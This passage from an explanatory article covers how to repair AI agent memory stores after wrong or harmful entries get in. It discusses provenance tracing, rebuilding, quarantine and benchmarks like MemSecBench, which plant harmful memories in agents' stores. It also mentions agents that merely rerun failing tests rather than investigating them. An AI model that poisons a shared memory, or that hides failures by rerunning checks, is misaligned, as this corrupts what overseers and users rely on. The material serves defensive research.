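Adding the rule to Mem0 took about 140 lines of code. The code stores each incoming message and lists every memory that Mem0 retrieves while processing it, along with up to ten earlier messages that Mem0 gives the model. It then records everything on that list as a parent of whatever the model writes.

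This catches derivations that declared sources miss, because a model can use a detail without citing it or keeping its wording. Ameur and colleagues inserted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, into long conversations and then asked the system to forget them. They compared the sound rule with a similarity rule, which recorded only the three items in the prompt most similar to the new entry. The surviving memories still revealed the subject of 13 of the forgotten messages under the similarity rule and none under the sound rule. After ordinary deletion, someone with access to all the files could recover information about 70 of the 71.

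To protect privacy, the system also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on its parents' keys. Destroying one key makes every descendant unreadable, even in backups. Repairing a mistake doesn't require making entries unreadable, and a company may prefer to keep the old text for later investigation.

The guarantee is weaker for agents that act, because it assumes that the original inputs don't depend on one another. That is reasonable for a user's messages but not for the results of an agent's actions, such as agent B's rerun of the checkout tests. The sound rule treats a test result as an original input with no parents, so an entry distilled from B's result but not from A's lesson would have no link to that lesson. Developers can prevent this by recording every entry in an agent's prompt as a parent of its run.

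### The forgetting radius

The sound rule can't tell B from C, so it removes both. Ameur and colleagues call the share of derived memories lost in this way the forgetting radius. If *f* original messages lie behind a memory and the system forgets a random fraction *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 0.01, a memory that came from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that came from 180 has a 16% chance. A summary of a whole session easily reaches 180, because the model that writes it also reads older summaries, each with its own ancestors.

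The table compares memories that a 7B Qwen model wrote from whole sessions with memories it wrote from groups of four consecutive messages, without any older memories in the prompt. The answer scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, out of 100, and cover only questions still answerable from the remaining messages.

| Measure | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
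| Average number of original messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost after forgetting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rebuilding | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Writing entries from small groups of messages greatly reduced the work of repairing them and also improved answers in these tests. But this method suits facts from conversations better than lessons from runs, since a model often has to read a whole run to find out why the run failed.

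Someone correcting a store would usually start from one wrong entry, not 1% of all messages. In an earlier test with a smaller model, forgetting one message erased an average of 58 of the 967 derived memories. With Mem0's normal settings, carrying out the requests to forget in a 60-message test left only 3 of 130 memories.

### Rebuilding from what survives

Ameur and colleagues had the same model summarise each affected session again from the remaining messages and memories. In the 1% case, redoing 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. Because the new summaries draw only on what remains, they can't bring back the removed text unless another message repeats it. To remove a wrong lesson, the developer would also have to leave old runs in which agents had followed it out of the rebuild.

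Items derived from a wrong entry can't always be rebuilt. MemoRepair, a system by Zhao and colleagues, rebuilds parents before their descendants and returns an item to use only after it passes a set of checks. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software tools, it restored 22% of the candidates for rebuilding after a deletion and 45% after a correction. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of long-running tasks, it restored 5% and 33%. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more. Correction allowed much more to be restored than deletion alone because many descendants needed something in place of the missing parent.

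Some entries derived from a wrong one may not need rebuilding, because other evidence supports them. Wang, Yu and colleagues trace everything that depends on a faulty memory, keep whatever has independent support, and redo the steps that led to the agent's answer. They tested this on 150 cases, telling each method which memories were faulty. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. The middle column shows the number of cases in which the agent answered correctly both immediately after the repair and after restarting with the repaired store.

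| Repair | Correct after repair | Correct again after restarting | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the store | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 51 | 29 | 4.1 |
| Have a language model choose what to repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Trace descendants and redo the steps behind the answer | 128 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Trace descendants and redo most steps | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |

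A shared store has to stay repaired, so lasting recoveries matter more than the immediate ones the paper highlights. The targeted repair had the most immediate recoveries of any method, at 128, but 94 cases stayed repaired, compared with 102 for the language model's choices. Redoing most steps kept the most cases repaired but needed about four times as many calls as the targeted repair. Failures came back most often when the fault was an outdated record that an earlier update should have removed.

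The test for independent support was also lenient. It kept 141 of 143 derived memories, and one sound source was enough to keep an entry even if it supported only part of that entry. In the derivation graph, the test would therefore keep D because of E, and agents would go on waiting five seconds.

### Seven recovery procedures

Entries like D, part right and part wrong, also caused the most trouble in a test by Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*. The project offers a common format for memory operations, so that the same command works with different memory software, and it includes a tool for cleaning a damaged store. To test the tool, Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries of five kinds in a store and scored seven recovery procedures:

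score = *H*(*E*, *U*) × *R*

*E* measures how much of the harmful content the procedure removed, *U* how much useful memory it kept, and *R* how well the store kept the harmful content from returning. *H* is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, 2*EU*/(*E* + *U*), which is zero if either is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of the seven methods, and removed four of the five kinds of harmful entry. A set of content detectors scored only 0.036 because they look for signs such as injected commands or leaked passwords, which a plausible false statement doesn't contain.

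The remaining kind was harmful content inside a legitimate entry from a trusted source. No automatic method that spared legitimate entries removed any of it, because deleting the harmful part would have deleted the true part too. The tool therefore hides suspicious entries from agents until a person has reviewed them.

The score of 0.64 is weak evidence about honest mistakes. The checkout lesson and IBM's pagination rule both came from trusted agents doing ordinary work, so deleting by source would have left them in place. Munirathinam also designed both the tool and the benchmark, and the test had only 30 entries.

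### Deletion, expiry, correction and quarantine

Deletion is the right choice when a person has asked a company to forget something, though the command may leave the data in place. Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into a history file. Munirathinam found that deleting an entry by its ID did nothing in Cognee, another memory product, because the software doesn't expose the real ID. But deleting an ordinary mistake leaves no record that the claim was wrong, so an agent that makes the same mistake later can store it again.

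Expiry removes entries by age or disuse, so nobody has to identify which ones are wrong. It clears out stale facts with little effort, but a rule based on disuse, like the one in Copilot's documentation, keeps a wrong entry that agents use often. Badly written rules can also do harm. In three of the five memory products that Munirathinam tested, an expiry rule with no conditions applied to every entry.

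A correction tells later agents what is true, but it works only if they see it. In the false-belief experiments, a message to every agent did more than articles refuting the belief. Overwriting the old text is a poor way to correct an entry. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested memories that new information had made outdated, such as a user's home in Sydney after a move to San Francisco. A system that rewrote entries in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. Their own system, which keeps the old text and marks it as superseded, answered all of them correctly.

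PACMI draws on truth maintenance, a technique from 1979 in which a program records the reasons for each belief and withdraws a conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. PACMI marks entries that relied on the old fact, such as restaurant suggestions in Sydney, as needing a check or as useful only for history. With this extra tracing, wrong answers fell from 11 to 3 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the agent usually saw the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the links between entries, which a real system would have to record.

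Quarantine hides an entry from agents but keeps it for review, so a mistaken decision is easy to reverse. It suits entries like D, where someone has to separate the true part from the false one. The review takes someone's time, and agents can't use the true part until the review is done.

A milder form of quarantine depends on what the agent is about to do. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps entries derived from an untrusted or withdrawn source in the store but marks them. The software blocks any high-risk action that relies on a marked entry. In less risky cases, it can request a fresh check or remove the doubtful content. It chose exactly the right response in 73% of 2,700 simulated tasks, which is probably too low for it to replace human review of serious actions.

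### Testing the repair

A test that looks only for the wrong entry can miss damage done by the repair. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful memories in 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software, then gave the agents a general request to clean up. On average, in cases where the harmful content had taken hold, agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time, but did so while keeping all the required useful memories only 56.1% of the time. Results for single combinations ranged from 21% to 93%, and no memory product was best with every agent and model.

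Rebuilt entries need to be tested on tasks as well as checked for the right format. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format, 88.6% of the bad rebuilt entries passed, and when they checked only results on tasks, 29.8% passed.

The store needs another test after agents resume writing to it, because an old run or a descendant that nobody found can bring the mistake back. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), found little research on repairing descendants or repeating the test once learning has resumed. In the shop, a developer could put the timing fault back into a separate copy of the software and watch whether agents investigate the failing checkout tests or just rerun them. Repeating this a few weeks later, when the distiller has processed new runs, would show whether the old advice has returned.
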